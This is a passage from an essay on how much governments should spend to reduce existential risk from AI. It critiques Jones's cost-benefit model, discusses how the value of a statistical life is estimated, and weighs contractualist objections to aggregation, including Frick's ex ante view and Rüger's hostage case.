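Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does less good than consuming it would. Jones reduces this to a simple condition:

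ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. WTP is the amount the person would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the person is 40 and will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is roughly 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half a percentage point, so WTP is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. The product of ξ, T and WTP is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the person should spend nothing. The person should also spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1%.

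The mistake seems to be the factor T. Giving up a share of income for ten years funds ten times as much safety research as giving it up for one year, and the condition includes that increase. But it also costs ten times as much, and the condition includes only one year of lost consumption. Without T, the baseline product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

Round numbers give the same answer. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes 0.25 percentage points of risk in the baseline, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The recommended programme spends 15.8% of income each year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and removes 0.33 points, worth about $33,000, so a purely self-interested person would turn it down.

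If people pay every year for a decade, the lower bound also falls, from 1.8% to 0.18% of national income, or about $56 billion a year. Far more than a third of the simulations would then give zero.

Large budgets can still be optimal after the correction if the risk is higher. With Jones's other baseline values, optimal spending rises above zero once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4%, and it is about 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century would pass the threshold if most of that risk fell within the next ten years, but not if it were spread evenly across decades.

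Jones's baseline assumptions are also very pessimistic about small budgets. On his curve, $400 billion would reduce risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion programme would reduce it by at least 0.1 percentage points, though their figure covers a wider set of dangers. The first few billion dollars should achieve much more than the curve implies if they go to the best projects.

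In his 2026 talk, Jones said that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is justified if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. His baseline curve gives a reduction of about 0.001 points. Someone who knows the field could reasonably think that real projects would reduce risk three times as much as the curve implies, but we can't determine whether they would from the value of a statistical life. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, but the 15.8% figure doesn't show that he is.

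### Replies from other economists

Two economists commented on the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and neither discussed the units in their written remarks. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York spoke about it at a meeting in July 2025. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs. He argued that Covid-19 caused deaths people could count and the costs of responding were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suspected that surveys of AI researchers suffer from framing effects and overconfidence.

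Lashkari also doubted that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. In the model, the only downside of safety spending is lower consumption. If it also delays useful AI, the total loss is larger than the model assumes.

He also asked whether people should maximise expected well-being when they don't know the probabilities. A cautious alternative is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability of catastrophe. That would usually favour more spending, unless the spending achieves nothing in the worst plausible case.

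Judith Chevalier was more favourable. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she wrote that Jones's core message, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, "seems incontrovertible". Her doubts were about who would pay. Jones names no institution that would do the spending, and a country that prevents extinction also protects countries that paid nothing. By contrast, people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves.

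She used asteroid defence to test whether governments value extinction risk as Jones does. She puts the total cost of the American programme at $3 billion, which she calls a generous estimate, and guesses that it has halved a risk of 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. Her figure is somewhat too low because she counts an asteroid that destroys one city as if it killed the whole population. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still far below the value agencies use for road safety.

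But a small budget doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may be leaving one another to pay.

Other work questions the model's assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) will harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing companies. When the market is large enough, the companies race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. A government could then reduce the risk by changing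 the companies' incentives, but Jones's model leaves out this option because its only decision is how much to spend.

None of this changed the main result. Jones published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and the chapter's abstract now places the danger in the next "decade or two". The book's editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, still give the baseline as around 16% of GDP in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

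### What a model with one person can show about aggregation

In Jones's model, the spending protects the life of the same person who gives up consumption. It doesn't trade one person's loss for another's gain, so a contractualist has no reason to object.

The N in the risk formula doesn't change this. If one American spent $13,000 on AI safety and nobody else did, her own risk would barely change. The choice in the model is about a rule under which everyone, including her, pays the same amount. The rule pools people's money, as when neighbours share the cost of a flood wall, but it doesn't require adding up their claims. Each person compares what the rule costs her with its benefit to her, and since everyone in the model is identical, they all reach the same conclusion.

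Chevalier says Jones must assume that losing all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual losses. Lashkari similarly asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The self-interested person in the model pays only for her own survival, so her choice doesn't depend on either point. The assumption becomes necessary when a government multiplies her willingness to pay by the population and treats the total as the value of preventing extinction.

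Everyone in the model agrees because Jones leaves out differences that could make them disagree. His representative person is about 40 and has average consumption. To someone much poorer or much older, the same share of income could easily be worth more than the extra safety.

The assumption that everyone faces the same risk is easier to accept, since extinction by definition kills everyone, but it is less realistic for smaller disasters. The costs of reducing the risk need not fall equally either. Jones asks whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, should fund safety research. AI companies and their customers would bear much of that tax, though everyone would share the protection.

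Differences in belief may be the hardest to set aside, because the best amount to spend changes sharply with the risk. On Jones's figures, a person who puts the risk at 2% should want to spend 23.2% of income, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% should want to spend nothing. A representative person with a belief between theirs would approve a tax that the sceptic sees as a pure loss. Whether the sceptic has a legitimate complaint depends on whose probabilities we use to assess her prospects, hers or the government's.

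Averaging can hide the fact that some people lose, even when everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a programme costs each person $1,000 and is worth $3,000 to half the population and nothing to the other half. A representative person would value it at $1,500 and accept it, although half the population would be $1,000 worse off. The programme passes the potential compensation test, but the people who would need compensating don't appear in the model. Philosophers who appeal to the separateness of persons object to a society trading off its members' gains and losses as one person trades off her own.

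## What is added up in a value of a statistical life

Jones's representative person pays for her own safety, so nobody has to lose for her to gain. The US government spends on behalf of about 330 million people who differ in income, age and attitude to risk, and it values their safety with a single figure, the value of a statistical life (VSL). Calculating and applying the VSL involves adding at several points, and a contractualist doesn't object to most of them.

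### Wages, purchases and surveys

Most American estimates of the VSL come from wages. Economists collect data on what thousands of workers earn and how often people in jobs like theirs die at work. They then adjust for education, experience and other factors that affect pay, and estimate how much pay rises with the risk of death. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives the VSL.

The method works only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and could have taken safer ones. People who mind danger least are the most likely to do dangerous work, and they accept less extra pay for it than most people would want, which lowers the estimate. People who can command high pay usually take some of it as safety, so many dangerous jobs are badly paid. An analyst who can't fully allow for this will also underestimate the extra pay for danger.

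Economists can also look at what people buy, such as airbags, smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. Someone who pays $40 for an alarm that cuts her risk of death by 1 in 100,000 values the cut at $4 million or more per statistical life. Someone who doesn't buy one may value the cut at less, or may never have thought about it.

Another method is to survey people about what they would pay for a lower risk of death. In an example from EPA, people would pay an average of $100 to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Surveys can include retired people, whom wage studies miss. But the payments are hypothetical, and few people have a good sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European agencies mainly on surveys.

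Estimates vary widely. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 behind the agency's figure, 21 from wages and five from surveys, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. Their mean is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. All the studies were published between 1974 and 1991, and EPA acknowledges that they may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. There is plenty of newer evidence, including a 2025 OECD review that covered 277 studies from 49 countries, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

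All these studies concern ordinary hazards. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would reduce each American's risk of death over ten years by about 1 in 1,800, or roughly 1 in 18,000 a year. That is an ordinary size for a safety policy, since EPA's regulations cut risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. The kind of risk is less ordinary, because nobody chooses to live under the threat of an engineered pandemic, whereas a roofer chooses his job and has some control over his safety. EPA says that how much people value safety depends on whether a risk is voluntary and how much control they have over it, but that researchers don't agree on the direction or size of the effect. Shulman and Thornley suspect that the standard figure is too low for catastrophes, because dying in a nuclear winter would be worse than dying in a car crash.

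### The official figures in 2026

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. These figures come from DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which took effect in its current form in March 2026. The 2025 figure is about twice the $7 million in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation.

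The White House's instructions to agencies are in Circular A-4, issued in 2003. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded the replacement. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* confirms that the 2003 version is back in force. The top of that version's range for the value of a statistical life is $10 million in 2001 dollars, or roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars.

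Agencies apply the same figure to everyone. EPA tells its analysts to use its central estimate whatever the age or income of the people affected. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to depart from this in 2024 with guidance that let analysts test the effect of valuing a child's life at $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value of a person's safety would halve when she turned 18. It also cited the outcry in 2003, when EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65.

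EPA has stopped applying its value of a statistical life to deaths avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone. Those avoided deaths had supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. In a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines, the agency said it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing the two pollutants, because doing so had given the public a false sense of precision. Resources for the Future replies that the agency has reported ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still counts the costs to industry in dollars although they are uncertain too. In May 2026 the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that a more precise method was on its way, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

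This is a problem for the present-generation case, under which governments would only have to extend a method they already use. An agency that considers deaths from air pollution too uncertain to price is very unlikely to agree to price deaths from advanced AI.

### Pricing, pooling and trading off

In the earlier example, 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate it. Removing the hazard costs $6 million.

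When someone decides that $1,000 is the most she would pay to reduce her own risk of death, she may add up the years she might lose or the holidays she would have to give up, but all of these losses are hers. The separateness of persons is therefore no objection to this kind of pricing.

No resident can remove the hazard alone, because the project costs $6 million and each would pay only $1,000. So the analyst adds up what all 10,000 would pay, gets $10 million, and concludes that the group can afford it. If each person then pays $600, each is $400 better off. This pooling does involve a sum across people, but the sum only establishes whether they can buy a shared good at a price that suits every one of them. It isn't used to answer anyone's complaint. Nobody has one, because each resident gets something worth more to her than it costs.

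If thirty households pay the whole bill instead, at $200,000 each, the project still passes. But justifying it by the total now means accepting the ruin of thirty households because thousands of other people each gain $1,000, far less than each of the thirty households loses. Critics of aggregation reject this kind of trade-off between people.

The potential compensation test doesn't distinguish the last two cases, because in both the winners could compensate any losers. If they actually did, the thirty households would get most of their money back and the case would become one of pooling. A critic of aggregation can therefore accept the arithmetic and still insist on knowing who would pay the tax and how much.

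Someone who objects to adding up small risks does not have to object whenever somebody loses. Suppose removing the hazard costs one resident $50 more than it is worth to her and saves another from a large risk. Comparing the two residents directly favours removal, without any adding. For the objector, adding up claims is a problem only when it lets many weaker claims override a stronger one. On a view that allows partial aggregation, even that is acceptable if the weaker claims are close enough in strength to the stronger one to be relevant.

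### The programme's price for one American

Shulman and Thornley present their result as a national total, but the calculation works just as well for one person. The programme takes 0.055 percentage points off her risk of death. At $7 million per statistical life,

0.00055 × $7 million = $3,850,

and discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to about $1,960. An equal share of the $400 billion cost is about $1,210. She gains $750.

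This calculation uses the population only to divide the total cost. It doesn't use the 181,500 expected lives, so it doesn't set a sum of many tiny benefits against any one person's interests. For an average American who pays an average share, the programme's benefit exceeds its cost. Counting only the $517 billion benefit to Americans alive today reduces the benefit per person to about $1,570 and the gain to about $360. With DOT's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and the first method of counting, the benefit per person rises to about $3,970.

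Infants don't pay taxes, so parents would pay their children's shares. A family of four would owe about $4,850 and receive extra safety for four people. That is still a good purchase if the parents value their children's safety as highly as their own, and most parents probably value it more.

A critic could reply that the calculation still adds across people, because the $7 million is an average of what other people would pay. That is true, and some people can lose even when the average person gains, as with Jones's representative person. Whether the programme benefits a particular taxpayer depends on her own willingness to pay, which can't be determined from the official figure.

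### Who would lose under an equal levy

The $1,210 cost is about 62% of the $1,960 benefit, so under an equal levy, anyone willing to pay less than about 62% of the assumed figure loses. This corresponds to a personal VSL below about $4.3 million. If the calculation counts only benefits to people alive today, the threshold is about 77%, or $5.4 million. Five of the 26 estimates in EPA's table are below both thresholds, but the estimates are averages from different studies, and differences in method probably explain much of the spread.

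Poorer people are the most likely to lose. A person on a low income may want safety as much as anyone, but $1,210 could be her rent. How many people would lose depends on how much willingness to pay rises with income, and EPA has used three values for this. With the highest, a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by 1%, so people with less than 62% of the average income lose. This would be a large part of the population, because a minority of high earners pulls the average well above the typical income. With the middle value, 0.4%, only people with less than about 30% of the average income lose. With the lowest, 0.08%, hardly anyone does.

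EPA uses these values to allow for growth in incomes over time. Its scientific advisers told it not to adjust for differences in income between people alive at the same time. The obvious moral reason is that a lower value for the poor could leave them with less protection from pollution. But this reason applies only if someone else pays for the protection. If a poor person has to pay for it herself, using a uniform value can make her buy more than she wants.

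The case is less clear for older people. If willingness to pay were proportional to the years a person has left, many people would lose. Shulman and Thornley's life-year total implies that the average American will have about 44 years left when the benefit arrives. People with fewer than about 27 years left then would be below the 62% threshold, including most people now over 45.

The evidence doesn't support such a simple rule. EPA reports that in some wage studies the VSL peaks in middle age, and in others it keeps rising. A survey by Alberini and colleagues, which EPA cites, found that people aged 70 and over would pay 20% less than younger people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, it is too small to make an older person lose.

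The wait probably matters more, because the cautious calculation assumes no benefit for ten years, and an 80-year-old has less than an even chance of living that long. On that assumption, she would be paying $1,210 for something worth less than $980 to her. The result is partly due to the cautious assumption, since a programme that began to reduce the risk in its second year would benefit her sooner.

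### Taxes that follow willingness to pay

The equal levy causes the losses. If the government could observe how much each person would be willing to pay, it could charge each of them 62% of that amount. The table compares the equal levy with this proportional charge for three people with different personal values.

| Personal VSL | Value of the programme to that person | Result of an equal $1,210 levy | Levy at 62% of value | Result of that levy |
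|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 million | $980 | loses $230 | $610 | gains $370 |
| $7 million | $1,960 | gains $750 | $1,210 | gains $750 |
| $10.5 million | $2,940 | gains $1,730 | $1,820 | gains $1,120 |

Economists call this Lindahl pricing, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. It raises the same money and leaves nobody worse off, so the payments that are hypothetical in the potential compensation test are actually made. Its weakness is that anyone who expects the programme to go ahead regardless has a reason to lie and say it is worth nothing to her.

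Income is a rough substitute for willingness to pay, and governments already tax it. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, a flat-rate income tax charges everyone in proportion to what the benefit is worth to them. If it rises more slowly, as it does under EPA's middle value, the same tax undercharges the poor and overcharges the rich. Someone with four times the average income would pay about $4,850 for a benefit worth about $3,410 to her. She could object to the $1,440 difference, but it matters less to her than a much smaller loss would to a poor person. A contractualist can give her that answer without adding anything up across people. The American federal income tax takes a larger share of higher incomes, so if it funded the programme, those who paid more than the benefit was worth to them would mostly be well off.

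Another approach is to leave the taxes alone and give more weight in the analysis to a dollar gained or lost by a poor person. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 proposed such weights. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, called them its most problematic component, since they would turn a test of efficiency into something else. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weighting as a way to overcome a bias against people on low incomes. Neither position should satisfy the critics of aggregation, because with a large enough television audience, a total, weighted or not, would still favor continuing the broadcast over rescuing Scanlon's technician.

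### Broome's objection

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a price for a small risk is a sound basis for policy. The economist and philosopher John Broome challenged that assumption in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), arguing that the price is finite only because nobody knows who will die.

Suppose that building a road will kill one resident of a town of 10,000. If nobody knows who will die, each resident might accept the risk in return for $1,000, and the road passes the potential compensation test if it is worth more than $10 million to its users. If everyone knows that the victim will be a particular woman, no sum would persuade her to accept, so the users can't compensate her and the road fails the test. It seems odd that a government may build the same road and cause the same death in the first case merely because it hasn't learned the victim's name, especially as it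 already knows that whoever dies would have refused any payment had they known.

The following year, the economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith, and separately Michael Jones-Lee, replied by defending the price that people put on a risk before they know the outcome. Governments and citizens both have to decide at that point, and a decision can be reasonable even if someone later has cause to regret it. Buying home insurance, for example, is reasonable even if the house never burns down. The objection might also rule out almost any large construction project, since nearly all of them will foreseeably kill someone.

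This is a good defence of a resident who takes $1,000 and accepts the risk, but a weaker defence of the test, because the test doesn't require anyone to pay her. If a government builds the road without paying her, it imposes the risk on her without the exchange that the defence relies on.

Better information can make a life-saving policy fail a cost-benefit test. Suppose everyone learns who would die from the hazard that costs $6 million to remove. The victim would give everything she owns to be saved, but that might be $300,000. The other 9,999 people now know they are safe and, if they are purely self-interested, will pay nothing. Total willingness to pay falls from $10 million to $300,000, so the project fails the test, although it would still save a life for $6 million. In this case the verdict reached without this information looks better, because the total under full information depends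 only on the victim's wealth.

Broome is right that the price depends on ignorance, but it doesn't follow that an informed price would be a better guide. His objection also gives little support to critics of aggregation when a policy saves lives and its costs are widely shared. In the outcome, 9,999 people each lost $600 so that one person could live, and a critic of aggregation would welcome that trade. A global catastrophe is a more complicated case, because the price then depends mostly on people not knowing whether it will happen.

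### Replies to the contractualist charge

A more general defence of cost-benefit analysis comes from John Hicks, one of the economists the Kaldor-Hicks test is named after. He argued in 1941 that a government that applies such a test consistently will probably make almost everyone better off in the long run, because the people who lose from one policy gain from others. If he is right, unpaid compensation matters less than it seems. The argument is plausible for small, scattered losses, but it fails for losses that one person can't recover from, such as death or a $200,000 bill, and for groups that lose repeatedly. Poor people could be such a group where benefits go to those willing to pay more.

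The dispute revived during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Stephen John and Emma Curran (the critic of longtermism) proposed contractualism as a guide to lockdown policy. They imagine a cost-benefit analysis that narrowly favours strict social distancing until a coffee chain points out how many customers will miss their morning coffee. Once the analyst adds up their frustration, the analysis favours the looser policy. John and Curran think that missing coffee shouldn't count at all when other people's lives are at stake.

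One answer is that small burdens can accumulate within a life. Suppose that a loose policy exposes old people to a risk of losing 5 units of well-being, and a strict policy exposes more young people to a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years. Each yearly loss is a fiftieth of what an old person could lose and looks irrelevant beside it, but over a lifetime the losses add up to 4.9 units. A contractualist who disregards the yearly losses ignores many people who each face almost as great a burden as the old, but one who counts them seems to let trivial harms outweigh grave ones.

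The contractualist can solve this problem fairly simply by judging each person's burden over her whole life. The young person's claim is then 4.9 units, which is clearly relevant. Contractualists never objected to adding up burdens within one life, so they can count the losses this way without changing their view. But they then can't dismiss a benefit because each part of it is small. A cut of 1 in 18,000 in a person's yearly risk of death becomes 1 in 1,800 over the decade, and if her government adopted every equally worthwhile safety measure, the combined cut could be much larger.

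Defenders also argue that contractualism has trouble with liberty. In an epidemic, anyone might infect anyone else, and John and Curran infer that the ethical starting point is a strict universal lockdown from which people must "contract" their way out. The same reasoning seems to apply to the common cold, which would mean closing every kindergarten. A contractualist will reply that people would contract out of a lockdown against colds, because it would burden each of them far more than it would benefit them. To the defenders, this reply sounds like cost-benefit analysis.

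Adding up everyone's gains and losses gives the same answer as each person weighing her own only when people's interests are alike. Nearly everyone catches colds and would hate a lockdown to prevent them, so each person can weigh the two for herself and reach the same answer as the analyst's total. With a dangerous virus, the old may gain years of life from a measure that makes the young lose a year of school. The analyst can still produce a total, but a contractualist has to compare what an old person and a young person each stand to lose.

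A more modest defence is that nobody proposes to govern by cost-benefit analysis alone. Officials can use it to find promising policies and then apply other principles, such as a presumption in favour of liberty or a limit on what any one household must bear. EPA likewise describes the analysis as one of many inputs. This defence is sensible, but it concedes much of the critics' objection. If a policy can pass the test and still be unacceptable because of what it does to thirty households, then passing the test doesn't justify the policy to those households.

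## Whether the spending can be justified to each citizen by their own prospects

If a programme improves every taxpayer's prospects, the government can justify it to each of them separately by pointing to her own interests. This is probably the best reply that defenders of the spending have to the critics of aggregation, and it doesn't use the cost-benefit test.

### Three vaccines for a million children

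Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) develops a form of contractualism that fits this reply. On this view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects beforehand (ex ante), so a complaint against a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is a thousandth as strong as one against certain death.

In Frick's main example, Mass Vaccination, a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. The available vaccines differ as follows:

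| Vaccine | What it does | Worst prospect of any child |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every child survives, but the virus paralyses one leg | Certain paralysis of a leg |
| Risky | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a separate 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death |
| Selective | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whose names are known die | Certain death |

Frick ranks the risky vaccine first, the safe one second and the selective one last. A contractualist who judges ex post would choose the safe vaccine over either of the others. About 1,000 children will die if the government uses the risky vaccine, and each will lose far more than the use of a leg. Frick thinks this reasoning overlooks a difference between the risky and selective vaccines. With the selective vaccine, the government knows which children it is leaving to die, whereas the risky vaccine gives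 every child an excellent chance of survival.

His argument for the risky vaccine starts with a single patient. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, puts numbers on it. Suppose that Ann is the only child with the virus, and that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8. The risky one gives her

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99,

so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it for her. Now a second child falls ill, in exactly Ann's position. Treating him takes nothing away from her, and the same reasoning applies to him. It applies to a third child too, and eventually to all million. At no point do the children's interests conflict, so it would be strange if the right choice for each became the wrong choice for all.

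If the government uses the risky vaccine, then whatever happens, it can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the information it had. It couldn't say this to any family if it used the safe vaccine. The argument supports the ex ante Pareto principle, since the risky vaccine gives every child the best prospects.

Frick limits the argument with what he calls the Decomposition Test. Suppose a government wants to pick a few people at random for dangerous medical experiments whose results will benefit everybody. The plan might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but afterwards the government has to experiment on particular people whose prospects are now terrible. The test requires that the government can justify each action to each person at the time it acts, so the experiments fail. Vaccination passes because each injection is good for the child who gets it.

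### A tax that buys safety

Suppose the government can either spend $10 billion on AI safety research over a decade or leave the money with taxpayers. The research costs about $30 per American. If it removes 1% of the AI risk that Ord estimates, it reduces each American's risk of death over the decade by about 58 in a million. At $7 million per statistical life, and with the same cautious discounting as before, that reduction is worth about $210 to each American, for a net gain of about $180.

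The programme is like Mass Vaccination, except that it imposes a small payment instead of a small risk. A typical taxpayer has no complaint against the programme, since it benefits her. She would have a weak complaint if the government refused to fund it.

Critics of aggregation disregard small claims only when those claims compete with much larger ones, so the weakness of that complaint doesn't matter here. If a taxpayer's only loss is $30 that she would otherwise have spent on herself, a benefit of $210 is enough to justify the loss to her.

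An equal levy to fund the full $400 billion programme would leave some poor and some very old people worse off, but if the levy funded only the AI research, nobody could lose more than $30.

### What Curran leaves open

Curran exempts prudential (self-interested) reasons because she is criticizing arguments from beneficence, the duty to do good for others. In her AI example, a philanthropist named Arthur chooses between two groups of strangers, neither of which is paying. A taxpayer's position is different because she helps pay for her own protection.

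Curran also calls the ex ante Pareto principle "extremely plausible" and treats violating it as a drawback of judging ex post. Those two points give the defender most of what they need to reply. She concludes that a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to attend to catastrophic risks, but she doubts that any theory can permit this and also consistently reject aggregation.

Her exemption of prudential reasons is still narrower than it looks, because setting a kind of reason aside doesn't mean accepting that it is decisive. I have a prudential reason to keep money I owe you, but that doesn't make keeping it right. A finance minister is also partly in Arthur's position, since she spends money that isn't hers and could spend it on other people. This makes no difference if the only alternative is for taxpayers to keep the money, but it could matter a great deal if the same $10 billion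 could pay to treat dying patients.

Counting only people now alive helps the defender here, because only they can have prudential reasons to pay. Contractualists may also give their claims more weight. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at someone with destroying a sealed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same. Zameska thinks we should destroy the box rather than fire the revolver, because contractualists owe justification to actual people, and there may be nobody in the box. Zameska defends this only for ex post contractualism, but the reason seems to apply more generally. The present-generation case counts only the deaths of people who certainly exist, although a catastrophe may not happen.

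### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger calls the argument from the single patient "very seductive" but thinks contractualists should reject it. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta's box has ordinary glass, and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25, and if you refuse, he kills everyone. If he shoots at Zeta's box, Zeta dies. If he shoots at the others, the heavy glass stops the bullets but cracks, and the splinters permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

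A contractualist should save Zeta. She stands to lose 10 units and each of the others only half a unit, and contractualists don't add the half-units together.

Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being there. The expected losses for each are:

- if the villain shoots at the last box, 1/26 × 10 = 0.38;
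- if he shoots at the other 25, 25/26 × 0.5 = 0.48.

Shooting at the last box gives every hostage the better prospect, so Frick's view implies that you should let that person die. You would be allowing a death to spare 25 people a much lesser harm. Contractualists object to this kind of choice when utilitarians make it, and the only thing that has changed here is that you can't see through the glass.

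Rüger argues that this reintroduces aggregation indirectly. Adding hostages doesn't make anyone's injury worse or anyone's death less bad, but on Frick's view it can change what you should do. With N hostages, each one's expected loss is 10/N if the person in the last box dies and 0.5(N − 1)/N if the others are disfigured. Both amounts are divided by N, so comparing them is the same as comparing the total losses, 10 and 0.5(N − 1). Frick's view therefore implies that you should save the person in the last box if there are fewer than 21 hostages, and let that person die if there are more than 21. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being would switch at the same number.

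He makes a similar point about the vaccines. Suppose that tests have identified the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine can't help, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. Every child's prospects are then the same as with the risky vaccine, so Frick's view permits the selective vaccine. If a technician recovered the list before the injections began, the selective vaccine would become impermissible. Suikkanen likewise objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views make irrelevant facts about identity morally important.

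Frick calls his approach "counting the numbers without aggregating". The number of hostages matters because it changes each hostage's own chance of being in the last box. Every hostage would want the villain to shoot at that box, and so would a parent who cared about only one of them. The view still protects the technician in the Transmitter Room, because everybody knows he is the one receiving the shocks and a larger audience does not improve his prospects.

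Frick considers a case in which the government could identify the children whom a vaccine can't help, but doing so would be very expensive. He thinks the government may go ahead without identifying them, because it can tell each child that there are justifiable limits on what it can spend to learn more about her case.

The two sides agree about what the theory implies but disagree about whether a person's interest in a gamble still justifies the result when the loser's fate is already settled but hidden. Rüger's view seems stronger in the case of the opaque boxes, since the person behind ordinary glass has no real chance of surviving the shot. Frick could appeal to other moral principles, as he does when his theory would let too many people die, but Rüger points out that concern for overall well-being also favours killing the hostage. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention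 Paradox"*, concludes that ex ante contractualism fits many of our intuitions about preventing harm but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

### Hidden victims and unlucky ones

A later proposal keeps much of Frick's view and implies that the hostage should be saved. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case in which a government must release a hazard over one of two American states. If it chooses Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose a leg. If it chooses California, exactly one of 40 million people will die, the one with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. On Frick's view, each Californian has a trivial complaint against a 1-in-40-million risk, so the government should spare Bob's leg and release the hazard over California.

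Steuwer replies that the person with the predisposition already exists and faces certain death, so her complaint is as strong as it would be if the government knew her name. Contractualists ask whether the government could justify its action to her, which doesn't depend on whether it can contact her. By the same reasoning, the person behind ordinary glass has a full complaint against dying.

Steuwer agrees with Frick when the risk is truly random. A vaccine that kills through a random mutation gives every child a real chance of surviving, while one that kills through an existing genetic trait is certain to kill particular children. Steuwer thinks the argument from the single patient works only for random risks, because in the genetic case some children would refuse the vaccine if fully informed. But this proposal has its own awkward result. It would permit the government to use a random device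 in the sky to save Bob's leg, even if the device were certain to kill one Californian.

The tax for AI research also has hidden losers, since some taxpayers have an undetected illness that will kill them before the research can help. Even if the government gives their complaints full weight, each is a complaint about losing $30, or about $1,210 under an equal levy for the whole $400 billion programme. The glass boxes case is disturbing because one person's life is sacrificed to improve everyone else's prospects, whereas this programme sacrifices no one's life as long as the money comes out of private consumption. Rüger's objection is therefore a serious problem for Frick's general theory but does little to weaken this use of it.

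Steuwer's distinction is also harder to apply to AI. In the Californian case, the government knows that someone has the predisposition, whereas nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will kill anyone. Facts about how companies train their systems may already determine whether those systems will be dangerous, but a government that doesn't know these facts can't identify a doomed victim even by description. It has to rely on a probability, and people disagree greatly about what it is.

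### A citizen who thinks the risk is negligible

The sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. On that figure, research that removes 1% of the risk is worth about $3 to each American, not $210. A taxpayer who agrees with the sceptics would pay $30 for that $3 benefit, a net loss of about $27 by her own estimate.

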